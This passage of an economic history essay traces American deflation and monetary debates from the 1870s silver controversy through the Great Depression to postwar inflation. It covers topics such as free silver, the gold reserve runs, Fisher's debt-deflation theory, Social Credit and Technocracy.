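Wage earners had a similar grievance. Prices fell along with money wages in the 1870s, but workers experienced this as a series of pay cuts. In 1877 the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad cut wages by 10 percent, and the strike that followed spread across much of the country. In 1894 the Pullman company cut pay by about a quarter but did not lower the rents on its workers' houses, so rent took a larger share of their pay, just as fixed mortgage payments took a larger share of farmers' incomes when crop prices fell.

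### From paper to gold, and then to silver

In 1875 Congress ordered the Treasury to resume exchanging the Civil War's paper dollars, known as greenbacks, for gold at the prewar rate on January 1, 1879. Investors had long expected this. Calomiris compared the yields of bonds payable in gold with those of bonds payable in paper, and estimated that in early 1873 investors expected the paper dollar to gain about 2.1 percent a year against gold. It actually gained 1.9 percent. His estimate depends on how much extra interest investors demanded for the risk of default on railway bonds, but it suggests that bond investors expected much of the deflation of the 1870s.

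Silver dollars had been legal money since the 1790s but were rare, because the metal was usually worth more than the coin. The mint struck only about $8 million in silver dollars between 1793 and 1877, according to Econlib's *Operation of the Act of 1878*. In 1873 Congress dropped the silver dollar from the list of coins, and hardly anyone objected. Then several European countries abandoned silver for gold, and the price of silver fell. Under the old law, people could now have turned cheap silver into dollars at a profit, and the dollar would have fallen to the value of the silver in it. From 1876, people who wanted higher prices called the 1873 law a crime.

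Supporters of silver coinage won a compromise in the Bland-Allison Act of 1878, which required the Treasury to buy and coin $2 million to $4 million worth of silver a month. Each silver dollar contained less than a dollar's worth of metal, but people could use it at face value to pay taxes, so it did not lose value against gold. By 1890 the Treasury had added $351 million of silver currency, while the total currency held by the public had grown by roughly $700 million.

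The price level still fell about 5 percent between 1878 and 1890. As long as the dollar was exchangeable for gold, American prices could not move far from prices in other countries on the gold standard. Extra silver money mostly replaced gold or banknotes that the country would otherwise have used. Free silver could raise prices a lot only by breaking the link to gold, which is why its supporters did not settle for limited silver purchases.

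*The Free Silver Movement in America* explains the movement as a protest against a shortage of small coins, worth half a day's wage or less, rather than a plan to shrink debts. The shortage may well have been real, but the movement mainly demanded silver dollars, which were too large a denomination to solve it.

### The run on the Treasury

Under the Sherman Silver Purchase Act of 1890, the Treasury had to buy 4.5 million ounces of silver a month, about twice as much as before. It paid with new notes, which it redeemed in gold on request, so each purchase gave the public another claim on the Treasury's gold. A law of 1878 also required the Treasury to put redeemed greenbacks back into circulation, where the next holder could redeem them for gold again. Tariff revenue was falling at the same time.

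The public exchanged about $36 million of notes for gold in 1892, $77 million in 1893 and $142 million in 1894. The Treasury's gold reserve fell from $121 million at the end of 1892 to below $100 million in April 1893, the level people had come to regard as the safe minimum. Banks failed, and a severe depression followed. President Grover Cleveland called a special session of Congress, which ended the silver purchases that autumn.

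The magazine Financial History calls the panic completely avoidable and blames the silver purchases, which had reached about 444 million ounces since 1878. Calomiris doubts that the purchases could have forced the country off gold. The Sherman Act created at most $54 million of new notes a year, while the public's demand for currency was growing by at least $56 million a year, an amount that rose with the economy. He thinks people feared a temporary halt in gold payments. Noteholders would have lost little in a halt, but nobody wanted to be last in line, so every fall in the gold reserve gave them a reason to redeem their notes quickly.

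There were also other causes, which neither account gives much weight. Railways had borrowed heavily to build lines that could not make a profit, and the Philadelphia and Reading Railroad failed in February 1893, before the worst of the run.

The reserve kept shrinking after the repeal and was down to $45 million in January 1895. Cleveland then bought gold from a group of bankers led by J. P. Morgan and August Belmont, who agreed to bring at least half of it from Europe. By the end of February the reserve was back up to $87 million.

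### What the doubt cost

Calomiris measured the fear of a cheaper dollar by comparing the rate that sound merchants in New York paid to borrow dollars for 60 days with a rate in gold. He calculated the gold rate from the New York prices of bills payable in London, since few people doubted that the pound would hold its value in gold. In January 1893 the two rates differed by 0.26 percentage points over 60 days. In June the dollar rate was 2.5 percent and the gold rate 0.49 percent, so a merchant who borrowed $10,000 for 60 days paid $250 in interest, compared with $49 for a loan in gold.

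The gap of 2 percent would be consistent, for example, with a one-in-five chance that gold payments would stop and the dollar would then lose 10 percent of its value. The gap may overstate this fear, because lenders in a panic also charge more for parting with cash. From late 1893 the gap was small, even in January 1895 when the gold reserve was nearly exhausted, so Calomiris infers that the bankers' rescue may not have been essential. The gap widened again to 1.17 percent in August 1896, during the election campaign.

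The dollar never lost its link to gold. Borrowers paid extra interest to cover inflation that did not come, so the real cost of their loans rose. Calomiris notes the irony that debtors had led the silver movement and suffered most from the doubt it created. British investors also took money out of the United States, especially in 1893, and capital became scarcer.

Colin Weiss (2020), in *Contractionary Devaluation Risk*, used news about silver policy between 1878 and 1900 to measure the economic effects of the risk of silver coinage. Congress often decided that policy for reasons unrelated to business conditions, so the news serves as a reasonably clean natural experiment. When the risk fell, corporate bonds that would have lost value with the dollar returned 1 percent more than safer bonds. When the risk rose, industrial production fell by an economically significant amount.

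### The 1896 election

The Democrats and the Populists both nominated William Jennings Bryan in 1896. Bryan wanted the mint to treat 16 ounces of silver as equal to one ounce of gold, when the market ratio was about 32 to 1, according to the Richmond Fed (2020). Someone could have sold an ounce of gold for 32 ounces of silver, had the silver coined, and used the coins to buy two ounces of gold from the Treasury until its gold ran out. After that, a dollar would have been worth its silver, a little over half its value in gold. American demand for silver might have raised its price and limited the dollar's fall, but every debt fixed in dollars would still have become much easier to repay.

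Bryan lost to William McKinley, who supported gold. Fulford and Schwartzman, in *The Benefits of Commitment to a Currency Peg*, used the result to test how much confidence in the dollar mattered. National banks, those with a federal charter, reported their accounts on October 6 and December 17, before and after the vote. Deposits and loans jumped between the two dates, while the coin in bank vaults barely changed. The banks' debts rose from an average of 67 percent of their assets before the election to 80 percent afterward. This increase was larger in states where banks had long held more coin, which makes sense if people who needed gold had been hoarding it for fear that banks would repay them in cheap dollars.

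Fulford and Schwartzman then looked for the same pattern across states at other times and used it as an index of confidence in gold. In most versions of their model, lost confidence accounted for 50 to 75 percent of the rise in business failures around the panic of 1893. After 1900 the index stopped mattering, even in the panic of 1907. The model's weak point is its assumption that only doubts about the dollar hit gold-using states harder than others. In October 1896, news of a crop failure in India raised wheat prices, and McKinley was also promising higher tariffs, both of which may have affected states unequally. The 50 to 75 percent estimate is therefore less certain than the jump in deposits within weeks of the vote.

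The Gold Standard Act of 1900 made gold the sole legal basis of the dollar. It required the government to issue bonds whenever the gold reserve ran low, without waiting for Congress. It also halved the minimum capital for a national bank in a small town, to $25,000, and let national banks issue more notes against the government bonds they held.

### Did deflation cause the panics?

Falling prices could cause a bank panic by making loans harder to repay, which would leave banks with losses and give depositors a reason to run. Casey Pender tested this in *Is Deflation Cause For Panic?* (2023), using monthly American data on prices, output and panics from the decades before 1914. Pender classed deflation as demand-driven when output fell along with prices, and as supply-driven when output rose. A fall in demand made a panic 3.4 to 8.4 percent more likely, while a rise in supply had no significant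 effect.

The years before the panic of 1893 are consistent with this. By Romer's estimates, prices fell 5 percent between 1890 and 1892 while output rose 12 percent, so the deflation was supply-driven and most borrowers should have coped with it. Prices then rose about 2 percent in 1893 and fell 6 percent in 1894, when the depression had already begun. Deflation did not set off the panic directly, though it must have made the aftermath worse for anyone in debt. It contributed indirectly by producing the silver movement, which led to the run on the Treasury.

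### More gold from the ground

A long fall in prices under a gold standard encourages people to mine more gold. The US mint paid $20.67 for an ounce regardless of other prices, so a mine that spent $22 to produce an ounce would lose money. If wages and the prices of supplies fell by 20 percent, the cost would drop to $17.60 and the mine would earn about $3 an ounce. At British wholesale prices, an ounce of gold bought about 64 percent more in 1896 than on average between 1867 and 1877, so prospecting paid better too. More gold should then mean more money, and prices should stop falling.

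World output of gold nonetheless stayed flat until about 1890, and then it rose quickly. These figures are approximate:

| Gold output, million ounces | 1890 | 1898 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 0.4 | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| Rest of the world | 5.3 | 10.1 | 13.4 |
| World | 5.7 | 13.9 | 22.2 |

Prospectors found the Witwatersrand gold field in South Africa in 1886. Its ore was plentiful but low in gold. The usual method caught gold on plates coated with mercury, but it lost much of the metal in ore from below the weathered top layer. In 1887 the Scottish chemist John Stewart MacArthur and his partners, the brothers Robert and William Forrest, patented a process that soaked crushed ore in a weak cyanide solution. The cyanide dissolved the gold, and zinc then drew it out of the liquid. Mines on the Witwatersrand began using the process in 1890 and could recover around 90 percent of the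 gold, even from waste heaps left by earlier methods.

The Klondike, in north-western Canada, is more famous but mattered much less. At its peak, around 1900, it produced roughly a million ounces of gold a year, less than a tenth of the world total. The first big shipments reached American ports in July 1897, after prices had begun to rise.

Gold output began to grow about 17 years after prices started falling in 1873, and prices stopped falling after about 23 years. American prices did not regain their 1879 level until about 1903, and in 1913 they were still about 3 percent below their 1873 level. A borrower with a typical mortgage would have had to repay or renew it four times before the correction began.

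Economic historians disagree about how much of the new gold was a response to gold's higher value. Hugh Rockoff argued in 1984 that much of it was, and that the search for better ways to treat ore was too. In 1994, Barry Eichengreen and Ian McLean thought the link was weaker, because discoveries also depended on where settlers had reached and on local conditions. In the 1890s, for example, hard times in eastern Australia led unemployed men to go west to look for gold.

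The size of the rise in gold output outside South Africa supports Rockoff's view. That output nearly doubled between 1890 and 1898, with increases in the United States, Australia and elsewhere at the same time. A single lucky find cannot explain such a widespread rise, but a higher value of gold and a new process available to everyone can. The timing looks more like luck. Gold was already gaining value in the 1870s, yet output from the known deposits did not rise for most of two decades. Nobody could have counted on finding the Witwatersrand, a goldfield unmatched anywhere, and without it the world would have had about 40 percent less new gold in 1913. If a money's supply is fixed in advance, as with some digital currencies, it cannot grow in this way when the money gains value.

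### More money on each ounce

Bank deposits also helped to end the deflation. In the earlier example of a gold-based system, the public held 20 cents in cash for every dollar of deposits, and the money supply was four times the monetary base. If people come to trust banks and hold only 10 cents in cash, while banks still keep 10 cents in reserves, the ratio of money to the monetary base rises to (1 + 0.1) ÷ (0.1 + 0.1) = 5.5, so the money supply grows by more than a third without any new gold.

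By Officer's figures, eleven major countries had about $6 of money in total for each dollar of gold coin in circulation in 1885, and $10 in 1913. The ratio rose partly because central banks collected coin and issued several times its value in notes.

Deposits had also been growing before 1896, but people had mostly held the extra money instead of spending it. After 1896, gold came in and confidence in the dollar grew. Currency held by the American public rose from about $1.5 billion in 1896 to $2.1 billion in 1900, and banks could lend more too. But because there were more deposits for each ounce of gold, banks could pay out a smaller share of deposits in gold during a panic.

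Rising prices gave farmers the relief that Bryan had promised. The last row of the first table shows that a borrower of 1898 repaid $1,000 that was worth only $886 in 1898 dollars. Bryan ran again in 1900 and lost by a wider margin, and silver played a much smaller part in the campaign.

### Two plans for a steadier dollar

Some economists wanted a remedy for falling prices that did not depend on gold mining. In 1887, Alfred Marshall proposed that the British government publish an official index of prices, and that people be free to write long-term contracts in units of constant purchasing power. Under such a contract, the farmer who borrowed $1,000 in 1873 would have repaid $818 in 1878. People would still have used gold for everyday payments.

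Marshall's plan removes the risk from changes in the general price level but not from changes in the price of one's own product. The corn farmer would still have needed 27 percent more corn to repay the debt, since corn had fallen further than other prices. The plan was also voluntary, so it could not help people who already had debts, and a lender who expected falling prices had no reason to offer it. Price indexes were new and crude, and few people would have based a mortgage on one.

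In 1911, in the book that set out his quantity equation, Irving Fisher sketched a plan to stabilize prices by varying the dollar's weight in gold. He later called it the compensated dollar. The American gold dollar contained 25.8 grains of gold coin metal (nine-tenths pure). Fisher would have replaced circulating gold coins with paper certificates that people could exchange for a varying weight of gold. If the price index rose 1 percent above its target, the government would add 1 percent to the weight, making it 26.06 grains. A miner would then receive fewer dollars for each ounce, people redeeming certificates would receive more gold for each dollar, and the money supply would grow more slowly. When prices fell, the government would reduce the weight. To offset the 14 percent fall in American prices between 1879 and 1896, it would have raised the official price of gold from $20.67 to about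 $24 an ounce, or less if the extra money had slowed the fall.

Speculators were an obvious problem for Fisher's plan. If people could see that the dollar was about to contain less gold, they would buy gold from the Treasury and sell it back at a higher price the next month. To remove the profit, Fisher proposed charging a fee for turning gold into money and limiting each adjustment to no more than the fee. But with a limit of about 1 percent a month, the plan could not keep up with a sudden change in prices, and it corrected prices only after they had moved. If prices kept rising, a heavier dollar would give every noteholder a larger claim on the same reserve. The dollar's exchange rate would also move with each adjustment unless other countries made the same changes.

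Congress never adopted the plan. In August 1914 most of the governments going to war stopped exchanging their notes for gold, and prices soon rose much faster than any gold rush had raised them.

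## Productivity, prices and the Depression, 1920 to 1939

American consumer prices roughly doubled between 1914 and 1920. They then fell 15.8 percent in the twelve months from June 1920, according to Econlib (2014), faster than in any twelve months of the Great Depression.

Wholesale prices fell 37 percent between 1920 and 1921, and those of farm products fell 41 percent. (Smiley's *The U.S. Economy in the 1920s* gives larger falls of 45.9 and 53.3 percent, which appear to be log differences.) In 1919 firms had hurried to buy materials before they became more expensive. When prices began to fall, firms stopped ordering and used up their stocks. Unemployment rose from 5.2 to 8.7 percent.

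The government and the central bank both cut demand. Federal spending dropped from $18.5 billion in fiscal year 1919 to $3.3 billion in 1922 as the war effort ended. The Federal Reserve raised its lending rate to as much as 7 percent, and the monetary base shrank by about 15 percent in a year. *We Must Deflate* (Shaw, 2016) found that officials kept money tight because they wanted lower prices and thought a slump would clear away unsound debts. Farmers spoke of the "Crime of 1920," a reference to the 1873 silver law that critics called the "Crime of 1873."

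Estimates of the fall in output range from about 2 to 7 percent, much less than the fall in prices. Vernon (1991) therefore argued in *The 1920-21 Deflation* that supply must have risen while demand fell, since both changes lower prices but have partly offsetting effects on output.

The slump was over within eighteen months. Coolidge Review's *The Case of the Self-Correcting Depression* credits the government's inaction, which let wages fall along with prices. Hourly factory pay did fall, but only by about 12 percent between 1920 and 1922, while consumer prices fell 16 percent. The government was not entirely inactive either, since the Treasury secretary, Andrew Mellon, pressed the Federal Reserve to lower its rate and soon succeeded. The rate started at 7 percent, which left plenty of room to cut. Farmers who had borrowed to buy land during the war boom struggled for much longer, and foreclosures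 stayed unusually high throughout the 1920s.

### Faster factories and flat prices

In 1900 a typical factory ran on one large steam engine, which turned a long overhead shaft. Belts connected the shaft to the machines, so they had to stand where the belts could reach them, and the whole shaft turned even if only a few machines were in use. By the 1920s factories were giving each machine its own small electric motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, on a single floor. This layout suited the moving assembly line, which carried the product past workers who each did one task. Ford cut the price of the Model T from $850 in 1908 to less than $300 in the mid-1920s.

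Between 1922 and 1927, output per factory worker rose about 3.5 percent a year, according to *Price Movements and Related Industrial Changes* (Mills, 1929). Wholesale prices as a whole fell only 0.1 percent a year, because farm prices were recovering from their collapse and rose about 1 percent a year, while the prices of other goods, including factory goods, fell 1.8 percent a year.

Between 1923 and 1929, real output in the United States rose 23 percent and total spending rose 22 percent, so by the quantity equation prices fell about 1 percent. Money grew somewhat faster than spending. The First World War had left the country with a large share of the world's gold, so the Federal Reserve could let money grow without endangering the dollar's link to gold.

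Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, estimate that manufacturing produced about three quarters of the growth in output per unit of all inputs in the 1920s, though it was only about a quarter of the economy.

### Should prices have fallen?

Some economists of the time thought it was a mistake to keep the price level flat. *Less Than Zero* (Selgin, 1997) revived their view and called their preferred policy a productivity norm. Under this norm, the price level should fall when goods take fewer inputs to produce and rise when they take more, as after a failed harvest. The central bank should offset changes in the velocity of money, but not these changes in production costs.

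In practice, total spending would grow only as fast as the inputs. If inputs grow at rate n and output per unit of input at rate a, output grows at roughly n + a. With spending growing at n, the price level changes by about

p ≈ n − (n + a) = −a

Output grew about 3.5 percent a year from 1923 to 1929, and output per unit of all inputs grew about 2 percent a year over the decade. Under the norm, spending would have grown 1.5 percent a year instead of 3.4 percent, and prices in 1929 would have been about 11 percent lower than in 1923.

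One argument for the norm is that it requires fewer changes in prices. Suppose one industry in ten halves its costs. If it halves its price, no other price or wage has to change. To keep the average price constant, the other nine industries must raise their prices and wages must rise too. Each of these changes takes time and may come late.

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek made a second argument, about credit. He reasoned that to keep prices level while output grows, banks must create more money, which they do by lending. The extra lending holds the interest rate below the level at which people would save enough to fund the projects firms want to start. Firms then start too many projects, and some fail when credit stops growing. The economist Dennis Robertson complained in 1928 that the Federal Reserve had "burgled the public" by holding rates down in years of fast-rising productivity.

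Selgin calls the 1920s a period of "relative inflation" because prices stayed level while costs fell. Profits at 99 industrial companies rose from $416 million in 1924 to $1,065 million in 1929, while total wages rose only about 6 percent between 1923 and 1929. Selgin concludes that easy money fed a stock market boom that had to end once wages and other costs caught up.

The profit figures make the gap look larger than it was, because 1924 was a recession year. Mills found that industrial profits grew 9 percent a year from 1923 to 1927, compared with about 21 percent in Selgin's sample. Share prices still rose 14.1 percent a year from 1922 to 1927. Selgin rightly notes that prices were flat in the year before the crash, so deflation did not cause it. But the Federal Reserve had raised its rate from 3.5 to 6 percent since the start of 1928 to discourage speculation, and that alone could have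 ended a boom.

Those who favoured stable prices worried about debts. Under the productivity norm, a farmer who borrowed $10,000 in 1923 and repaid it in 1929 would have repaid about 12 percent more purchasing power than he received. A carmaker with falling costs could have borne this easily, but the farmer could not. Stable prices also leave interest rates further from zero. And a central bank can check a price index every month, while economists still disagree about productivity in the 1920s.

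In TheMoneyIllusion's *Some thoughts on Selgin's productivity norm*, the economist Scott Sumner, who introduced the Cato Institute's (2018) edition of Selgin's book, suggests a compromise in which a central bank could aim for money wages to grow 2 percent a year. Prices would then be about level in ordinary times, but would still fall when productivity grew unusually fast.

The 1920s do not prove either side right. Prices in Britain fell 2.4 percent a year between 1922 and 1927, and about a tenth of insured workers were unemployed, but this deflation came from Britain forcing its prices down to return to gold at the prewar rate, not from productivity. Selgin concedes that relative inflation explains little of how deep or long the Depression was, and he faults Hayek and other Austrians for opposing monetary expansion after 1929. The productivity norm calls for expansion whenever prices fall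 without a gain in productivity.

### The collapse of 1929 to 1933

The table shows total US changes over each period, based on the national accounts and Friedman and Schwartz's estimates of income and money. Velocity is calculated from the other figures.

| Total change, percent | 1923–29 | 1929–33 | 1933–37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money supply | +27 | −31 | +42 |
| Velocity | −4 | −21 | +15 |
| Total spending | +22 | −45 | +63 |
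| Real output | +23 | −26 | +43 |
| Price level | −1 | −26 | +14 |

Between 1929 and 1933 output fell by a quarter, and about a quarter of the workforce lost their jobs. Spending fell even further, so falling demand caused this deflation.

Most of the fall in the money supply came from bank failures. In the summer of 1929 the public held roughly 9 cents in cash for each dollar of deposits, and banks kept about 8 cents in reserve, so the money supply was about 6.4 times the monetary base. As banks failed, people withdrew cash, and the surviving banks held more reserves in case their own depositors did the same. By March 1933 cash had risen to about 23 cents per dollar of deposits and reserves to about 12 cents, and the money supply was only 3.5 times the base. The Federal Reserve had let the base grow by less than a fifth, but the base would have needed to grow by more than four fifths to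 keep the money supply steady.

Economists disagree about how much of the fall in the money supply caused the fall in spending and how much resulted from it. Firms that expect to sell less also borrow less, which shrinks the money supply. Either way, demand was too low, and the central bank could have created more money.

The gold standard made officials reluctant to do so and spread the deflation from country to country. When Britain left gold in September 1931, foreigners feared that the dollar would be next and exchanged dollars for gold. The Federal Reserve responded by raising its rate from 1.5 to 3.5 percent in the middle of the slump.

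In 1928 the Swedish economist Gustav Cassel warned, in a passage that the Cato Institute reprints, that countries rebuilding their gold reserves after the war would compete for too little gold. He argued that only restraint in their demand for it could prevent a lasting fall in prices and a worldwide depression. Robert Giffen had explained the deflation after 1873 in a similar way, but the two shortages differed in size and in how quickly they came.

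### Debt and deflation

In *The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions* (1933), Irving Fisher argued that great depressions result from too much debt followed by a fall in the price level. New inventions often lead to such debt, because an investor who expects to earn 100 percent a year and can borrow at 6 percent will borrow a great deal. Fisher thought this had happened in the 1920s.

The theory begins when debtors or their creditors take fright. Fisher described nine steps:

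1. Debtors sell goods, shares or property in a hurry to raise cash and repay what they owe.
2. Repaying bank loans destroys deposits, so the money supply shrinks, and people also spend money more slowly.
3. With less money changing hands, the price level falls.
4. Firms' assets lose value but their debts do not, so their net worth falls by more than prices do and some go bankrupt.
5. Profits fall as well, because firms' receipts drop faster than their costs.
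6. Firms that are losing money cut output and dismiss workers.
7. Losses and unemployment make people pessimistic.
8. Pessimists hoard money, and velocity falls again.
9. Interest rates on safe loans fall in money terms, but because prices are falling, real interest rates rise.

Each step in Fisher's account of debt deflation makes more debtors sell. Fisher warned that he had listed the steps in logical order, and that in a real depression they overlap and repeat. A debtor who sells a stock of cloth to repay a loan acts sensibly, but when thousands do so at once, cloth prices drop and every remaining debt becomes harder to repay. Debt grows in real terms whenever prices fall by a larger percentage than the number of dollars owed.

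Fisher estimated that by March 1933 Americans had cut their debts by about 20 percent, while each dollar bought 75 percent more goods. The real debt was therefore 0.8 × 1.75 = 1.4 times its 1929 level. A dollar that buys 75 percent more implies that prices had fallen by 43 percent, a figure based on volatile wholesale prices. Measured by the price of all output, which fell 26 percent, the real debt rose only about 8 percent. But debtors pay out of income, and total income had fallen by 45 percent, so debts were about 46 percent heavier relative to income than in 1929. Fisher's conclusion that the debt burden grew therefore holds even with a more cautious price index.

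Fisher thought that heavy debt without falling prices would lead to a milder slump, and that falling prices without much debt would do far less harm. That may help explain why the sharper fall in prices of 1920 and 1921 did not turn into a spiral. It ended quickly, and many debts were recent and smaller. Statistical studies of many deflations can test how well this holds in other countries and periods.

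The theory leaves out wages, which were also slow to fall. In late 1929 President Herbert Hoover asked large employers not to cut pay, and most complied for more than a year. Between 1929 and 1931 factory pay per hour fell about 9 percent, while wholesale prices of industrial goods fell about 18 percent. An hour of labour therefore became about 11 percent more expensive relative to the prices firms received (0.91 ÷ 0.82 = 1.11). Without a matching gain in productivity, employers cut jobs.

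Lower wages would have helped each employer, but they would also have left workers with less to spend and to repay their debts. By 1933 hourly pay had fallen almost as much as consumer prices, and unemployment was at its worst. Sticky wages explain why a fall in spending put so many people out of work, but not why spending fell.

### Too many goods or too little money

Shops had unsold goods, factories stood idle, and customers had little money. Many people took this as proof that machines produced more than wages could buy. Fisher thought they were "mistaking too little money for too much goods".

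C. H. Douglas, a British engineer, had been making the argument about wages since just after the First World War. He founded the Social Credit movement, which rested on what he called the A+B theorem. The booklet *The A+B Theorem* (1972) reprints his 1931 statement of it. Each firm makes two kinds of payment. Group A goes to people, as wages, salaries and dividends. Group B goes to other organisations, for materials, bank charges and other outside costs. A firm must recover both in its price, so the price is at least A + B. Douglas concluded that because people receive only A, they can never buy everything that firms produce.

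Suppose a farm grows grain, a mill grinds it and a bakery sells the bread. These are one week's payments, with profits counted in A:

| Firm | Paid to people (A) | Paid to other firms (B) | Price of its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | £100 | £0 | £100 |
| Mill | £50 | £100 | £150 |
| Bakery | £50 | £150 | £200 |
| Total | £200 | £250 | £450 |

Douglas compared one firm's income payments with its full price, but the public buys only the final product. The bakery seems to confirm the theorem when considered alone, because it pays people £50 and charges £200. It pays the other £150 to the mill. The mill pays £50 of that to its own people and £100 to the farm, which pays it to the farmers. Together the three firms pay people £200, the price of the bread. One firm's B payments become A payments by firms further back in the chain.

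Social Credit supporters replied that timing matters, because the farm paid the farmers for this week's grain months ago and they have already spent the money. In a steady economy this objection fails, because the farmers are now earning another £100 by growing grain for future bread, and they can spend that money on bread today.

In a slump the timing does matter. If the farm expects poor sales and pays out only £60 this week, people receive £160, while bread made from earlier grain still costs £200. At that price £40 worth of bread goes unsold, the bakery orders less flour, and the mill cuts its payments. Sales also fall short if people save £20 and nobody borrows it to spend. American firms invested about $17 billion in 1929 and about $2 billion in 1933. The 1933 figure was much less than the wear on their existing buildings and machines, whose cost they still tried to recover in prices.

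Douglas had therefore seen that spending can fall short of the value of output, which many economists of the time denied or considered a passing problem. His mistake was to treat the shortage as permanent and built into accounting. Under Social Credit, the government would create money to hold down prices and pay every citizen a dividend. In the slump, an extra £40 a week would have sold the remaining bread. But in the steady economy, creating £250 a week to fill the supposed gap would have meant £450 of spending on £200 worth of bread, and the price would have more than doubled.

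*The Social Credit Fallacy*, by a socialist critic, similarly argues that there was no permanent shortage of purchasing power. Douglas's supporters came to find the theorem a burden. Joseph defended it against the British economist Hugh Gaitskell in *The A + B Theorem*, but warned that debating it let opponents fight on a topic that was hard to follow. Voters in the Canadian province of Alberta elected a Social Credit government in 1935 after its leader, William Aberhart, promised every adult $25 a month. The federal government and the courts blocked its banking laws, and the province never paid the monthly $25.

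### Technocracy

Technocracy became a craze in American newspapers in the winter of 1932 to 1933. Its leader, Howard Scott, worked with a group at Columbia University that charted output, employment and energy use in American industry. Scott concluded that machines were replacing workers so quickly that an economy based on prices and wages could not last. If production needed hardly any labour, people who lived on wages would be unable to buy what the machines made.

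Scott proposed that engineers run industry and that the government replace money with energy certificates. The total issued would match the energy available for production, and each citizen would receive an equal share but could not save or trade the certificates. Reporters then discovered that Scott had exaggerated his engineering credentials, and Columbia ended the project in January 1933.

The forecast was partly right. Mills had already reported that between 1922 and 1927 factory output grew 4 percent a year while factory employment fell 0.7 percent a year. But displaced workers, or others in their place, found jobs in shops, garages, offices and construction. Unemployment was 4.8 percent in 1923 and 4.6 percent in 1929. If machines had caused the unemployment that followed, the country would have produced as much as before with fewer people, but it produced a quarter less.

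The argument about jobs does not show what would happen if machines could do nearly all work, including the new jobs. Scott was describing that possibility, but he wrongly thought the slump meant it had arrived. Even then, the problem he identified would be about who receives the income from production. The machines' owners would receive the income from them, and whether the price level fell would depend on how much the owners, the government and everyone else spent.

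### Leaving gold

The recovery provides a test of these explanations. If prices had fallen because machines increased output faster than purchasing power grew, further technical progress should have lowered them again. If a shortage of money had caused the fall, more money should have raised prices even as production became more efficient.

President Franklin Roosevelt took office in March 1933, closed the banks for about a week and let the sound ones reopen. In the following weeks the government stopped exchanging dollars for gold, and in January 1934 it raised the official price of gold from $20.67 to $35 an ounce. Fisher's compensated dollar would have made this kind of change gradually. The country's existing gold could now support 69 percent more dollars, and more gold arrived from Europe. From 1933 to 1937 cash and checking deposits grew nearly 10 percent a year. Over the same period,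 output rose 43 percent and the price level rose 14 percent.

Productivity also grew quickly. *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (Field 2003) compares 1929 with 1941, two years when the economy was fairly busy, so that the slump would not distort the result. Outside farming, output per unit of all inputs rose 2.31 percent a year between those years, compared with 2.02 percent in the 1920s. *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (Field 2026) gives an estimate of almost 3 percent. Field attributes the growth to factories finishing the switch to electric motors, governments building roads, bridges and airports, and companies doing more research, even in the worst years. Industrial research laboratories employed 6,274 scientists and engineers in 1927, 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940.

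Bakker and colleagues estimate that productivity grew 1.86 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s. Their measure includes farming and counts better-educated workers as a larger labor input, which leaves less growth to attribute to technology. They also reject Field's later adjustment for workers still idle in 1941, because prices and wages were already rising quickly by then. Their criticism of Field's headline claim is persuasive, but it makes little difference here because they too find faster progress in the 1930s than in the 1920s.

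Productivity growth of 1.86 to 3 percent a year would have lowered prices by 20 to 30 percent between 1929 and 1941 if spending had grown only as fast as inputs. Consumer prices in 1941 were about 14 percent below their 1929 level. But they had fallen 24 percent by 1933, while output was collapsing, and then began to rise when monetary policy changed, gaining about 14 percent during the recovery.

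Demand did not cause all of the rise in prices. Industrial production increased by more than half between March and July 1933. Late that July the government began pressing employers to raise hourly pay and shorten the working week, and production fell back in the autumn. The government's industrial codes also let firms agree not to undercut each other. Higher costs and weaker competition can raise prices, but they reduce output, so they cannot explain four years in which prices and output both grew.

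Other countries provide some independent evidence. Sweden and Britain both left gold in September 1931. Fisher reported that Sweden had kept its price level within 2 percent of its target for nearly two years, and British industrial output had passed its 1929 level by 1935. France, whose factories had access to much the same technology as Britain's, stayed on gold until 1936, and its industry produced at least a fifth less in 1935 than in 1929.

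Fisher thought better monetary policy could have stopped the slump almost entirely if Benjamin Strong, the head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, had not died in 1928. But Fisher added in a footnote that the United States would eventually have had to leave the gold standard or raise the price of gold, because more countries wanted gold, trade was growing and mines would not produce enough. Growing output was part of the problem, but only because the monetary system could not keep up with it.

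American money growth stopped in 1937, after the Federal Reserve doubled the reserves that banks had to hold and the Treasury kept newly arrived gold from adding to the monetary base. In 1938 output fell about 3 percent and consumer prices about 2 percent, with no sudden gain in factory productivity to explain the lower prices. Recovery resumed after both policies eased, but in 1939 consumer prices were still 19 percent below their 1929 level. Someone who borrowed $1,000 in 1929 and repaid it in 1939 gave back the equivalent of $1,233 in 1929 dollars.

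## Cheaper computers in an age of inflation, 1950 to 1995

Someone who borrowed $1,000 in 1950 and repaid it in 1960 gave back the equivalent of $814 in 1950 dollars. For the same loan taken out in 1970 and repaid in 1980, the figure was $471 in 1970 dollars. Between 1950 and 1995, the yearly average of American consumer prices fell only once, in 1955, by less than half a percent. Over the same years, factories automated steadily and the cost of computing fell faster than any other cost on record.

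| Percent per year | 1950–60 | 1960–70 | 1970–80 | 1980–90 | 1990–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour in manufacturing (approximate) | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Real output, whole economy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Total spending | 6.1 | 7.1 | 10.3 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| Consumer prices | 2.1 | 2.7 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 3.1 |

Factory productivity grew about as fast in the 1970s, when consumer prices more than doubled, as in the 1960s, when they rose by less than a third. Productivity growth was weaker in the rest of the economy. Reed College's *Case of the Day* describes how productivity in the United States and other rich countries grew quickly until about 1973 and then slowly for two decades, even as firms bought more and more electronics.

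Gold no longer limited the money supply. Since the 1930s only foreign governments had been able to exchange dollars for gold. In 1968 Congress dropped the rule that the Federal Reserve must hold gold against its notes, and in August 1971 President Richard Nixon stopped selling gold to foreign governments too. Between 1960 and 1995 the money supply (M2) grew almost twelvefold, while real output slightly more than tripled.

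### The automation scare

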